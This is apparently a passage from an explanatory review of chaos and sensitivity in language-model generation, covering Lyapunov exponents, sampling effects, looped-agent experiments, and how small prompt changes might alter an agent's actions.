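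The disturbance lasted because the model kept attending to the altered prompt. Jaca and colleagues showed this by limiting how far back each token could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With a very short window, they diverged almost immediately. With a medium window, they often never diverged, because the altered prompt had left the window before any token changed. With a long window, they diverged after a delay. The experiment is therefore closer to a lasting input change than to the single disturbance of the state that defines a Lyapunov exponent.

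The jumps that Jaca and colleagues interpret as a sign of chaos can occur without exponential growth. Suppose a disturbance shifts the gap between the top two scores by 0.01 at every token and never grows. If the gap is smaller than that at one token in 1,000, the texts will typically diverge after about 1,000 tokens. For a disturbance a tenth as large, the gap would be small enough at about one token in 10,000, so the texts would take ten times as long to diverge. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, the smaller disturbance would delay the divergence by only 23 tokens. Measuring the delay for disturbances of several sizes could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

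### Why sampled text has no ordinary Lyapunov exponent

Over any fixed number of tokens, a small enough disturbance normally changes none of them, so an exponent for infinitely small disturbances doesn't capture the token change that makes the texts diverge. The exponent had the same problem with the resetting unit used earlier to explain stable chaos. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent, so they instead report the number of tokens before the first difference.

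Random sampling also makes sensitivity harder to measure, because two runs of the same prompt usually diverge even without a disturbance. One remedy is to use the same random numbers for both copies, just as both receive the same inputs when a conditional exponent is measured. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 in one copy and 0.61 in the other, with only one alternative. Independent draws give different tokens almost half of the time, but draws that use a shared random number differ only 1 percent of the time.

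The result then depends on how the software samples tokens. A common method lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token on which a random number falls. Suppose there are ten tokens and a disturbance moves 1 percent of the probability from the first to the last. Each of the nine boundaries between tokens shifts by 0.01, so the copies, given the same random number, choose different tokens 9 percent of the time. If the two affected tokens were next to each other on the line, only one boundary would shift, and the copies would differ 1 percent of the time. An exponent calculated this way would therefore depend partly on the order of the tokens in the vocabulary.

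Feeding back a probability-weighted blend of tokens avoids the problem, because the blend changes continuously. In one such experiment, *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.091 per step for a small Qwen model. Although the hidden state was chaotic, the most probable token at each step followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps. People use language models with sampled tokens, though, and the exponent measured with blended tokens may not apply to that use.

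*Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) studies ordinary token generation and calculates a "Lyapunov-like" quantity that tries to remove the effect of sampling noise. It covers nine language models at nine temperatures, with higher temperatures making token choices more random. The distance between texts from different prompts, measured in the model's internal representations, fell substantially during generation and then fluctuated around a level above zero. The paper treats its fitted numbers as specific to each generation setting, not as constants of the model.

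*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review from November 2026, says that the divergence of nearby texts has been measured but that the exponent of generation "has not been measured for language models". It also leaves open how many directions in a model's state expand as the model writes. It raises the further difficulty that a text generator's state is the whole text so far, which gets longer with every token, so the state never repeats.

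The review's own experiments show that the same weights can produce very different long-run behaviour depending on the sampling settings. They used two old, small models, GPT-2 and a Pythia model. When the most probable token was chosen every time, each model ended up repeating itself on 37 of 40 prompts. At a temperature of 0.3, 68 percent of GPT-2's texts still ended in a loop, and at 0.9 or above none did.

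### Prompts that settle and prompts that wander

Many agents feed a model's whole answer back to it with a new instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) tested two such loops for 50 rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both started from the same sentence about music connecting people. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. In the other, it had to write a one-sentence summary and then an abstract negation of the main idea.

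Tacheny scored the similarity in meaning between sentences, with 1 for identical meaning. Under the rewriting prompt, consecutive sentences scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Under the negation prompt, consecutive sentences mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original mostly stayed below 0.2. Tacheny calls the rewriting loop contractive and the negation loop exploratory.

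These names describe how one text changes from step to step, but contraction and chaos concern how the distance between two texts changes. For example, if a rule adds 5 to a number at every step, the number never settles, but two numbers that start 1 apart stay 1 apart. Tacheny started the negation loop from only one sentence, and testing whether it is chaotic would require starting it from two almost identical ones. The difference between the two prompts still suggests that the instruction can determine whether a loop settles, which is useful to a developer.

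### Different words, different answers and harmful actions

Divergence in text matters only if it changes something people care about. Suppose a coding agent has to delete some temporary files. After a small change to its prompt, it might explain its plan in different words and then run the same command. It might instead choose a different solution, which could be right or wrong, or it might delete the wrong folder.

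Jaca and colleagues measured differences in hidden states and in the meaning of sentences, which are closest to the first of these outcomes, but did not test whether the final answers changed. A model can solve a mathematics problem by two quite different arguments and get the same number, just as a looped model can reach the same Sudoku grid by two routes.

Outputs also don't have to diverge for long to cause harm. One wrong token in a folder name is enough, because the command can cause damage as soon as it runs. A changed prompt could alter that token even in an agent whose texts hardly ever diverge, and an agent with unpredictable wording could still reliably avoid the mistake.

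When text is sampled randomly, the wording varies from run to run even with the same prompt, so it makes more sense to compare how often each outcome occurs than to compare individual texts. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in 1 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 8 percent with a slightly altered one, the alteration is dangerous. None of these studies of looped models or generated text measured harmful actions in this way.

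Feedback from tools can also affect how sensitive an agent is to input changes, as feedback from the environment does for a robot. For example, an error message might let an agent correct a mistake it would otherwise build on. According to the review, delayed feedback can destabilise mechanical systems that are stable without it, but whether this happens to language-model agents is an open question.
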